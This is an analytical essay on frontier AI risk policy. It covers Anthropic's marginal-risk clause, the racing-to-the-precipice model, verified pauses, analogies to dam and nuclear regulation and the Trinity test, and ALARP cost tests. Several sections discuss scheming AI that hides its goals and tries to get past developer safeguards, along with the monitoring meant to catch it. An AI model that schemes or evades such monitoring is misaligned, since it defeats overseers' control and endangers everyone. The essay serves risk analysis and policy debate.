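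Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on such an argument to proceed, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide, but if the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

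An appendix lists the situations in which competitors' behaviour would bind Anthropic to do more:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
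| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for the situation in the invented example, a close race against a careless rival. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in cases the appendix does not cover. In the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

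In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the clause about competitors to the first policy of 2023. That policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

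Other companies have written similar clauses. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerously capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI had to confirm that this had happened, announce the reduction, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

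### Which world to compare with

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that the company had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One reader in the online discussion called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and thought the old text had clearly described the policy as unconditional.

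Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They argue that if Anthropic had kept its pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to describe its marginal risk as small even when it was not. They prefer an open change of policy. But they worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release will not alarm the public the way a pause would have. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without adopting Anthropic's new reporting.

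A company can also make its case look better by switching baselines. It may measure the benefits of its AI against a world without advanced AI, and the risks against a world in which rivals build it anyway. But if rivals will build it anyway, they will also produce most of the medical cures, and if they won't, the company is creating the danger as well as the cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) separates the two cases, writing that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The lost benefits and the danger from rivals shouldn't be added together, because they belong to different scenarios.

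The baseline can also rise with each release. Suppose that ten companies take turns releasing models, and each model adds half a point of risk. Every company can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 5 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes risk management as reducing a risk until it is acceptable, whereas a purely marginal test sets no acceptable level for the total risk.

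The baseline also depends on the company's own conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can lower the overall risk by making other companies copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad trade if even the best current safety is inadequate. In the invented example, the rival's 10 percent might have been lower if the careful company had never entered. Amodei can point to practices that spread, but nobody can observe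 how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects caution when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

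A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures enmity, where 0 means teams do not care which of them wins safely and 1 means a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

The solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that adds a little safety gains in proportion to its chance of winning, 1/n, because its victory becomes safer. It also loses in proportion to s × e/μ, because it is more likely to hand victory to a rival. The two balance when

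s = μ / (n × e)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With μ set to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 0 | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 20 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent |

Teams are less cautious when there are more of them and more enmity between them. A higher μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners, so teams are more careful. For two teams at full enmity, doubling μ eliminates the risk.

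Disaster can become more likely when rivals know each other's capabilities. If two teams at full enmity have this information, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, with s equal to the lead divided by e. The average lead is one third when μ is 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. Public rankings of AI models supply this kind of information. Anthropic's promise to delay follows the same pattern, since it applies only while the company has a significant lead.

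We cannot use the model to estimate the size of the real risk, because it assumes a single race with one winner and teams that understand exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are. It also leaves out agreements and regulators, but adding a regulator is simple. If every team must choose complete safety, all of them lose the same amount of speed, so their order in the race doesn't change. The most capable team still wins, and nobody causes a disaster. A team that adopts the same rule alone, however, will probably lose.

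### Would the companies stop together?

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did, Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, an account of a conversation with Stuart Russell. Russell believes that every head of a major AI company "wants to disarm", but that one who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and then be ousted by investors (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

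Gilman calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even when the other cooperates. The executives' statements describe an easier problem, which game theorists call an assurance game. In the invented example, a company that cared only about the total risk would wait if it were certain that its rival was waiting, because 1 percent is a lower risk than any it could get by racing. Inspections could provide that certainty and so solve an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. The real case probably lies between the two, because a company that broke the agreement might capture an enormous market.

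In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps to slow AI development, starting with inspections. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Bostrom makes a similar case for a short delay.

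Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Neither reply is a full endorsement, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and Musk did not commit to any policy. Dario Amodei said that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

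Actions since then have gone further, mostly at Anthropic. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators and plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is evidence that a company can hold something back even if its rivals don't. But a company that delays a release can go on training, so the pause does not test whether Anthropic would accept falling behind its rivals.

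Amodei's November essay also makes his willingness to stop harder to interpret. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He wants American law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI improves itself and how fast frontier AI advances overall. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That condition doesn't mention competitors, so even he seems to accept that competition does not justify every level of risk.

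Governments have done less. The White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to take steps similar to embedded evaluation, but the accord is voluntary. The American government has shown that it can stop a single product. Gilman reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because of the cyberattack abilities it showed in tests, then lifted the order a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House had begun discussing a regime like the one for approving medicines. Russell also said that one unnamed chief executive expected no serious government action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and considered that the best case. This is second-hand evidence of one person's view, though it fits the slow progress so far.

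### Competition under a common rule

Boeing cannot excuse a failed safety analysis by telling the FAA that its competitor Airbus would otherwise sell a worse aircraft, because Airbus needs the same approval to sell to American airlines. Requiring approval from both also protects a careful manufacturer from a rival that would save money by skipping a backup system. Reactor makers are in the same position, and some have exceeded regulators' requirements, as General Electric did by adopting a stricter design goal for core damage.

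Common rules do not remove competitive pressure. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to match a new Airbus model, and two of them crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed commercial pressure and weak FAA oversight, among other causes. But regulators could still stop the MAX from flying, even though it was already in service and Boeing stood to lose billions. They grounded it around the world, for 20 months in the United States, and airlines flew other aircraft while Boeing corrected the design.

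Aviation regulators can influence foreign manufacturers because those manufacturers want to sell in their markets. An AI developer could cause a global catastrophe without selling anything abroad, so refusing market access is a weaker threat. Nuclear power is a closer parallel. Britain could not regulate France's reactors, but HSE did not let British operators run less safely for that reason. However, most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover much of the danger, at least for now.

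### Acceptable to whom, and answerable for what

Industrial practice gives one reason to think competition does change the limit. HSE thought society could demand less risk from something it was free to refuse, and Australia's dam authorities allow existing dams ten times the risk of new ones. If rivals will certainly build AI, a careful company might claim to be managing an existing hazard. The same tenfold allowance would raise HSE's upper boundary to one in 1,000 a year. The middle guesses for catastrophe from scheming, at one in 2,000, would fall within that limit, but the 8 percent in the invented example would still be about eight times too high.

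That allowance is hard to justify, though. London cannot get rid of the Thames, and building a barrier does not make the tide rise faster. A rival company may well speed up in response to a competitor, but it can also agree to stop. Companies are choosing to create this hazard, so one that contributes to it cannot treat it as a natural hazard like the tide.

Competition changes what one company should do. If joining the race lowers the risk from 10 to 8 percent and no agreement is available, joining may be the better choice, just as jumping from a third-floor window may be the best way out of a fire. But the people exposed still face an 8 percent risk, whichever company leads, and they have no more reason to accept it than if one company had created all of it.

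Competition mainly changes who is responsible for the risk. If two factories each discharge enough poison to make a river deadly, each can truthfully say that the river would be deadly without its own discharge. A regulator holds both to the discharge limit. The same approach would make each AI developer responsible for the danger of its own system, and governments responsible for the gap between the 8 percent risk that a race produces and the 1 percent that a common rule could achieve. Russell puts most of the blame on governments, whose tolerance of the race he calls "a total dereliction of duty".

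A company that relies on marginal risk has to state the total risk as well as its own share, and let outsiders check both figures. Because its excuse is that no agreement to wait exists, it also has to work for one. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish overall assessments and to report its efforts to encourage regulation, but Williams and Freund think those efforts fall short of what its own argument commits it to. If a company declined a credible agreement to wait, competition would no longer excuse any of the risk it created.

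## What happens when no safe alternative exists?

Dam owners and nuclear regulators sometimes let a facility run at a risk above their own limits because closing it would be impossible or would leave people in more danger. Someone who accepts the industrial limits but still wants to build advanced AI soon could appeal to this exception. They would have to show that society has no safer option, since the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reserves the exception for "exceptional reasons" and large benefits alone don't qualify.

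### Dams above the line

When a dam's estimated risk is above the Bureau of Reclamation's risk threshold, the Bureau does not automatically empty the reservoir. Its engineers first ask how much they trust the estimate. If new information could easily bring the estimate below the threshold, they usually start by investigating, for example by drilling into the foundation or updating the flood forecasts. If they are confident that the risk is high, they look for ways to reduce it. They then give the dam one of five priority ratings.

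| Rating | Typical situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate | Direct evidence of a condition that could destroy the dam, in normal operation | Interim measures and permanent repairs |
| 2. Urgent | Very high risk; a failure may have begun but is not far advanced | Faster permanent repairs; serious thought about interim measures |
| 3. High | Fairly high risk, often from a rare flood or earthquake | Study of permanent repairs; perhaps interim measures |
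| 4. Moderate | Risk near the line, or above it with little confidence in the estimate | Routine monitoring may be enough |
| 5. Low | Fairly low risk, high confidence, a modern or recently modified dam | Routine monitoring |

The calculated risk alone does not determine a dam's rating, because the Bureau doesn't expect estimates for different dams to be fully consistent. A dam with water already carrying soil out of its foundation will normally rank above one with the same calculated risk from a rare earthquake.

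Permanent repairs can take years, so the Bureau may reduce the risk in the meantime. The cheapest measures are public education, emergency drills and closer monitoring. The next options are stockpiling materials to plug a leak, making some repairs early and changing how operators release water. The last option on the Bureau's list is to hold the reservoir at a lower level, which is generally the most expensive and effective measure. Interim measures only have to leave the risk lower than it would otherwise be, even if it stays above the line.

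The Bureau cannot simply remove a dangerous dam, because Congress has ordered it to provide the benefits that its dams bring. Demolition would also be a major construction project on an already weak structure, and the towns and farms that use the water would need another supply. But the Bureau can make a dam somewhat safer by storing less water behind it.

The Bureau has more freedom with a new dam, and it expects the risk to be "comfortably below" the line. It also wants new dams to add no appreciable risk to the total from all its dams. For a repaired dam, its rule of thumb has been to aim for a risk ten times below the line. If the line is one in 10,000 a year, the repaired dam should be at about one in 100,000.

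Under one exception to that rule, the Bureau may take over a dam that is too risky if the present owner cannot maintain it, because refusing would leave the public in greater danger. A careful AI company can make a similar argument for joining a race, claiming that the technology is safer in its hands. But the company adds another developer to the race, whereas the Bureau's takeover does not add a dam.

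### Reactors and waste stores above the limit

ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes a similar division between old and new plants. Besides its boundaries for individual risk, ONR has an upper target of one in 100,000 a year and a lower target of one in 10 million a year for accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people. A new plant should at least meet the upper target, and ONR expects good modern practice to bring the risk down to the lower one. A new reactor design must also be at least as safe as any comparable plant operating or being built anywhere in the world.

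ONR accepts that an older plant may run at a higher risk and still satisfy the ALARP rule, because changing a finished reactor costs far more than changing a design. The operator must compare the plant with the standards for a new one and close each gap unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR does not normally let an operator justify a risk above the upper level on the grounds that the plant will soon close.

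According to Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, the regulator renamed the upper level from "Basic Safety Limit" to "Basic Safety Level" and explained the change to the industry in January 2007. Apart from the limits fixed by law, the figures are now targets to meet as far as reasonably practicable. A plant above the upper level can therefore stay open, but only if its operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can and can show that there is no practicable way to reduce it further in the short term. ONR says that no facility should run at this level of risk "unless there is no alternative", and it considers closing any that does.

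A store of radioactive waste is a clear example of having no safe alternative. Operators can shut down a reactor, but waste remains dangerous whatever they do. Some British stores date from the country's early military and civil nuclear programmes and are unsuitable for long-term storage. Opening them to remove the waste temporarily makes an accident more likely. Leaving them alone lets them decay until an accident becomes even more likely than during removal, and makes the eventual removal harder.

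Suppose that an old store has a one in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a given neighbour. Emptying it would remove the danger, but the work would take five years and raise the chance to one in 2,000 a year during that time. Leaving the store alone for 50 years gives the neighbour about a 1 percent chance of dying. Emptying it gives about 0.25 percent, although for five years the risk is five times the upper boundary of one in 10,000. If the store is also getting weaker, the case for emptying it is even stronger.

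ONR may allow this kind of temporary increase. It considers how far the risk exceeds the targets, how uncertain the estimates are and whether the long-term gain justifies the short-term danger. It does not relax the legal limits on radiation doses, and it always expects operators to show that they control the hazard.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

During the Second World War, scientists faced a possible extinction risk but had strong reason to think that stopping was dangerous too, because they feared Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was so worried that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere that he traveled to Michigan to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

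The hypothesis came from Edward Teller, who was thinking about a more powerful weapon in which an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. According to Nautilus, he proposed that nuclei of nitrogen, the main component of air, might fuse too. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

The reaction would spread only if fusion added energy to the heated air faster than the air lost it as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out however hot the air is at the start. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself then reworked the problem, with generous estimates of how hot a bomb could get, and concluded that there was no danger. The margin of safety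 shrank at higher temperatures, but reaching temperatures high enough to cause concern would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any under consideration. Even then, a further loss of energy to light would have stopped the reaction.

Their report dates from 1946, a year after the first bomb test, according to the forum discussion *Uncovering the Mystery of the 1991 Atomic Bomb Ignition Papers*. The scientists had made their main calculations before the test, but the government kept the report classified until 1973, so for nearly 30 years the public could not check the reasoning.

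Most people first heard of the danger in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. The claim that he set a risk limit of three in a million comes from that interview, but later accounts of it disagree. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, in Scientific American, gives the figure as "slightly less" than one in three million, and describes it as the risk Compton had calculated before approving the test, not a limit. One in three million is a ninth of three in a million. If it were the limit, the 0.5 percent risk from the middle guesses for scheming would be 15,000 times too high.

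In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the three-in-a-million version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." According to Time, Bethe had told a Senate committee soon after the war only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". He may have been speaking cautiously to politicians, or have become more certain as the calculations improved.

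The case is poor evidence that people will accept a substantial risk of extinction in wartime. The physicists went ahead because they believed the risk was essentially zero. Compton reportedly told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This is a recollection from many years later, but in it a leader of the project rejects the argument that a terrible enemy justifies gambling with everyone's lives. The project also continued after Germany, the threat that first made it seem necessary, surrendered two months before the test.

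British regulators allow for emergencies. HSE says that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war". But ONR does not weigh national security in its decisions, because it has neither the authority nor the knowledge to judge it. An AI developer that wanted a higher limit to stay ahead of a hostile state would have to persuade a government, not a safety regulator.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* draws a different lesson from the bomb project. It argues that the scientists tested a frightening hypothesis until the evidence was strong enough for the decision they had to make, and that people who warn of AI catastrophe should meet the same standard. Otherwise, it warns, the possibility of extinction makes almost any sacrifice seem tolerable. This is a fair demand of anyone who wants to restrict AI because of a mere possibility.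 But the physicists made sure that the air would not burn before anyone set off the bomb, rather than asking Teller to prove that it would. AI developers have no equally conclusive argument that scheming could not cause a catastrophe.

### Is AI an exceptional case?

People who want superintelligence soon could compare the present world to a decaying waste store. Leaving things as they are is also deadly, because disease, ageing and dangers such as engineered pandemics would remain. A launch would raise the risk briefly and might then reduce it permanently. On this view, a regulator who considers only the launch risk is like one who forbids workers to empty the store because opening it is dangerous.

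Opponents of a rapid launch reply that no threat makes superintelligence the only hope, even if it might work better than the alternatives. Ageing does not threaten the species, governments can prepare for pandemics with vaccines and disease monitoring, and engineers can work on deflecting asteroids.

The comparison with a waste store also fails in other ways. A store gets harder to empty as it decays, whereas a launch should become safer the longer it is delayed, as long as safety research is making progress. Unlike stored waste, a scheming AI would be trying to get past its developers' safeguards, so a developer could hardly claim the control over the hazard that ONR always expects. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security threats, because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately and does not suit that kind of estimate.

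Superintelligence is also a new hazard rather than an existing one that somebody has to clean up. Under ONR's rules, a new plant's risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be close to one in 10 million a year. The middle guesses for scheming, at one in 2,000 a year, are 5,000 times higher than that and 50 times higher than the level ONR tolerates for old plants.

The argument for an exception would be much stronger if every alternative were impossible or just as dangerous. The main alternatives are delaying, building narrower systems, and agreeing on a pause that outsiders can verify.

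### Delay

Delaying superintelligence would leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. Toby Ord estimates a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic over 100 years, which is equivalent to about 0.034 percent a year, or 0.34 percent over a decade. Suppose that superintelligence would end this danger at once, and that nobody would reduce it otherwise. A ten-year delay would then improve humanity's chance of survival only if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.34 percentage points.

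Whether it could depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

- If AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, ten years of research would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it.
- If the risk is 0.5 percent, as in the middle guesses for scheming, research would have to remove about two thirds of it. A one-year delay would have to remove about a fifteenth.

People who are most worried about AI therefore have a strong case for a long delay, while those who think the risk is small have a reason to keep it short. The calculation favours an early launch because it ignores other measures that could make a pandemic less likely and the time any AI would need to end the danger. It also leaves out people who would die of old age during the delay.

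A company without a clear lead would also need its competitors to wait. Even if everyone kept to a delay, it could fail in two main ways. Research might make little progress on schemers that hide what they are. Chips and methods might also keep improving, so that when training resumed, developers could build much more capable systems all at once, with less time to learn from weaker ones.

### Narrower systems

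Developers could instead build AI for specific tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or finding tumours in scans. This would nearly remove the risk from scheming. Carlsmith's estimate applies to systems that pursue goals coherently and understand their own situation, and a program that only predicts protein shapes does neither. It would also be easier to test, because it has no goals that would lead it to behave differently when observed.

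Narrow systems can also deliver some benefits early. When ONR judges whether an operator has done enough, it recognises that a modest risk reduction made quickly can be worth more than a larger one that takes many years. A tool that helped cure one common cancer within five years might save more lives than a general system that could cure every cancer but was too dangerous to switch on.

The main weakness of this alternative is that nobody knows how much narrow tools can achieve. Ageing involves the whole body, and research on it may need systems that can plan experiments and combine results from many fields. Each added ability would make the tool more useful but also more like the systems that worry Carlsmith. Companies would have a strong commercial incentive to keep adding abilities, so a rule would have to define where narrow AI ends. Developers would then argue about cases near the boundary.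 Narrow systems could also help someone make a biological weapon.

### A verified pause

In a verified pause, every leading developer would stop training more capable systems, and inspectors would check that they had. Inspectors could look for the huge data centres full of specialised chips needed to train the largest models. Research on better training methods would be much harder to detect, and as those methods improved, a developer could break the rules with less equipment. The United States and China have a hotline, but letting inspectors into each other's data centres would be a much bigger step.

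A pause can be safer than a race even if one side might cheat. In the invented race between a careful and a reckless company, the risk was 8 percent if both raced, 10 percent if the reckless one went ahead alone and 1 percent if both waited. Suppose both agree to wait, but there is a 30 percent chance that the reckless company secretly breaks the agreement. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 percent, less than half the risk of racing. The agreement remains safer until the chance of cheating reaches about 78 percent.

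The result depends on how dangerous cheating would be. If the reckless company's secret project carried a 40 percent risk, perhaps because it would have to work without outside scrutiny, the agreement would be worthwhile only if the chance of cheating were below about 18 percent. These figures don't account for Amodei's worry that an authoritarian state might build AI first. Better inspections would help with both problems by making cheating less likely and exposing it sooner.

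If governments tried a verified pause and it broke down, a careful developer's claim to have no alternative would be much stronger. But to meet ONR's other conditions, the developer would still have to show that it had used every practicable way of reducing the risk in the short term and had a plan to bring the risk down as soon as possible. The equivalent of lowering a dam's reservoir would be to run the system with fewer abilities, fewer copies and no access to the internet or its own code, even if that made it much less profitable.

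## How much safety spending would these industries' rules require?

People also use the comparison to argue for more safety spending, which doesn't require agreement on a halt. The industries already have a rule, ALARP, under which an operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Applied to scheming, the rule can justify spending anywhere from millions to trillions of dollars. The amount depends much more on how dangerous a schemer would be and how much the spending would achieve than on the probability of scheming.

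### The cost test

The test comes from a 1949 judgment against the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal as saying that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may refuse only if the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the owner refuse a precaution that cost slightly more than it was worth, but the British test would not. HSE also quotes the courts as saying that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

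Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an operator divides the cost of a safety measure by its benefit and may reject the measure if the result is greater than a "disproportion factor". HSE doesn't set a fixed value for this factor, which starts at about 1 and rises with the likelihood and severity of the accident. According to slides from a pipeline industry meeting (UKOPA, 2006), it is rarely above about 30.

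To compare a cost with a risk, analysts need a price for reducing risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about this size.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates hydropower dams in the United States, explains how dam owners can apply the test in FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016). It cites Australian guidance with a factor of 10 for risks just below the tolerable limit, falling to about 3 for risks a hundred times lower. FERC converts the Australian bands to ratios using a life value of about $10 million. In dollars per life saved, they are:

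| Case for the measure | Risk just below the limit | Risk about 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Under $5 million | Under $2 million |
| Strong | $10 million to $20 million | $3 million to $10 million |
| Moderate | $20 million to $100 million | $10 million to $30 million |
| Poor | $100 million or more | $30 million or more |

FERC's version leaves small gaps between some of the bands.

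Suppose a dam causes an average of 0.0005 deaths a year, half the limit, and a $1 million repair would prevent 0.0004 deaths a year for 50 years. The repair would save 0.02 lives, worth $200,000, so it would cost five times its benefit, or $50 million per life. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under the Australian guidance the case for it is moderate.

FERC does not impose a factor, but it strongly recommends that owners calculate the ratio for each option. It does not consider whether the owner can afford the work, though it may allow more time. As in HSE's scheme, the cost test applies only below the limit. If a dam's risk is above the limit, the owner should normally reduce it to the limit "regardless of cost considerations".

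### Scheming in dollars

The same arithmetic applies to scheming if the catastrophe is human extinction. The value of a safety programme is the number of people protected, times the value of a statistical life, times the risk the programme removes. The risk removed is the chance that a system is a schemer, times the chance that a schemer acts and succeeds, times the share of the resulting risk that the programme eliminates.

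Under the middle guesses, the chance of scheming is 25 percent and the chance that a schemer acts and succeeds is 2 percent, which gives a combined risk of 0.5 percent. Suppose a programme removes a fifth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, it would save 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. This is $10,000 per person, or about 12 percent of one year's American GDP. The estimate leaves out everyone outside the United States and all future generations.

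The next table changes one value at a time. The ranges for the first two rows come from the published estimates of scheming and the low and high guesses for the later steps. The range for the third row is an illustration, since nobody has measured that value.

| Value that changes | Range | What the risk reduction is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scheming | 10 to 30 percent | $1.4 trillion to $4.1 trillion |
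| Chance that a schemer acts and succeeds | 0.05 to 40 percent | $85 billion to $68 trillion |
| Share of the risk that the programme removes | 0.1 to 50 percent | $17 billion to $8.5 trillion |

Across their ranges, the chance of scheming changes the answer by a factor of three, the programme's effectiveness by a factor of 500 and the later steps by a factor of 800. Effectiveness could also be zero, in which case the programme is worth nothing however dangerous schemers are. With all three values at the bottom of their ranges, the reduction is worth only $170 million.

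The method breaks down at the top of the table. Americans cannot pay $68 trillion, more than twice what they produce in a year. The $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and they cannot keep paying at that rate as the risk grows. Multiplying by a disproportion factor makes this worse, since a factor of 10 would turn $3.4 trillion into $34 trillion.

The test works better for single precautions. FERC points out that ALARP is meaningful only for a specific proposal to reduce a risk, so "spend more on AI safety" is too vague to pass or fail. Suppose developers could monitor every action of their AI systems for $500 million, and that this would cut a schemer's chance of success by a tenth. Under the middle guesses, the monitoring would save 170,000 American lives on average, at about $2,900 each. Under the low guesses, with a total risk of 0.0075 percent, it would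 save 2,550 lives on average, at about $196,000 each. Both figures are far inside the "very strong" band. A developer under this rule could not refuse on the grounds that the monitoring would reduce its profits or that its rivals spend less.

### What economists recommend

Jones modeled in 2024 whether the benefits of AI justify the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that companies will build it and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

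Jones then builds a model with a single extinction risk at the end of ten years. His baseline assumptions are:

- The risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything extra.
- Money can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The share is 8.3 percent if the risk starts at 0.5 percent, 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if the model counts one future generation the size of the present population. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including starting risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent,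 because the risk was very small or the spending achieved too little.

However, the baseline recommendation seems to fail Jones's own test. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, or a quarter of the cost. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one year's lost consumption, while it measures the value of life in single years. With that corrected and the other assumptions unchanged, spending would be worth its cost only if the initial risk were above about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, it would justify about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so the corrected model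 still supports enormous spending for people who accept those figures. At the 0.5 percent of the middle guesses, it doesn't support such spending unless safety research is much more effective than Jones assumed.

His effectiveness figures are assumptions. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said he could not tell exactly what the right number was.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* According to Jones, they observe that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risk without giving any weight to future generations. A government that uses $10 million per life to decide on road safety can justify such spending with its usual method, although critics often assume that concern about extinction depends on caring about trillions of people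 not yet born. The method only estimates how much a given reduction in risk is worth, so evidence is still needed that the spending would achieve that reduction.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid that problem by assuming a payment that removes all of the risk. They find that even if the risk is around 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year, forever. They call the present underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". Their figure is best read as a ceiling, because no available research programme would remove all of the risk.

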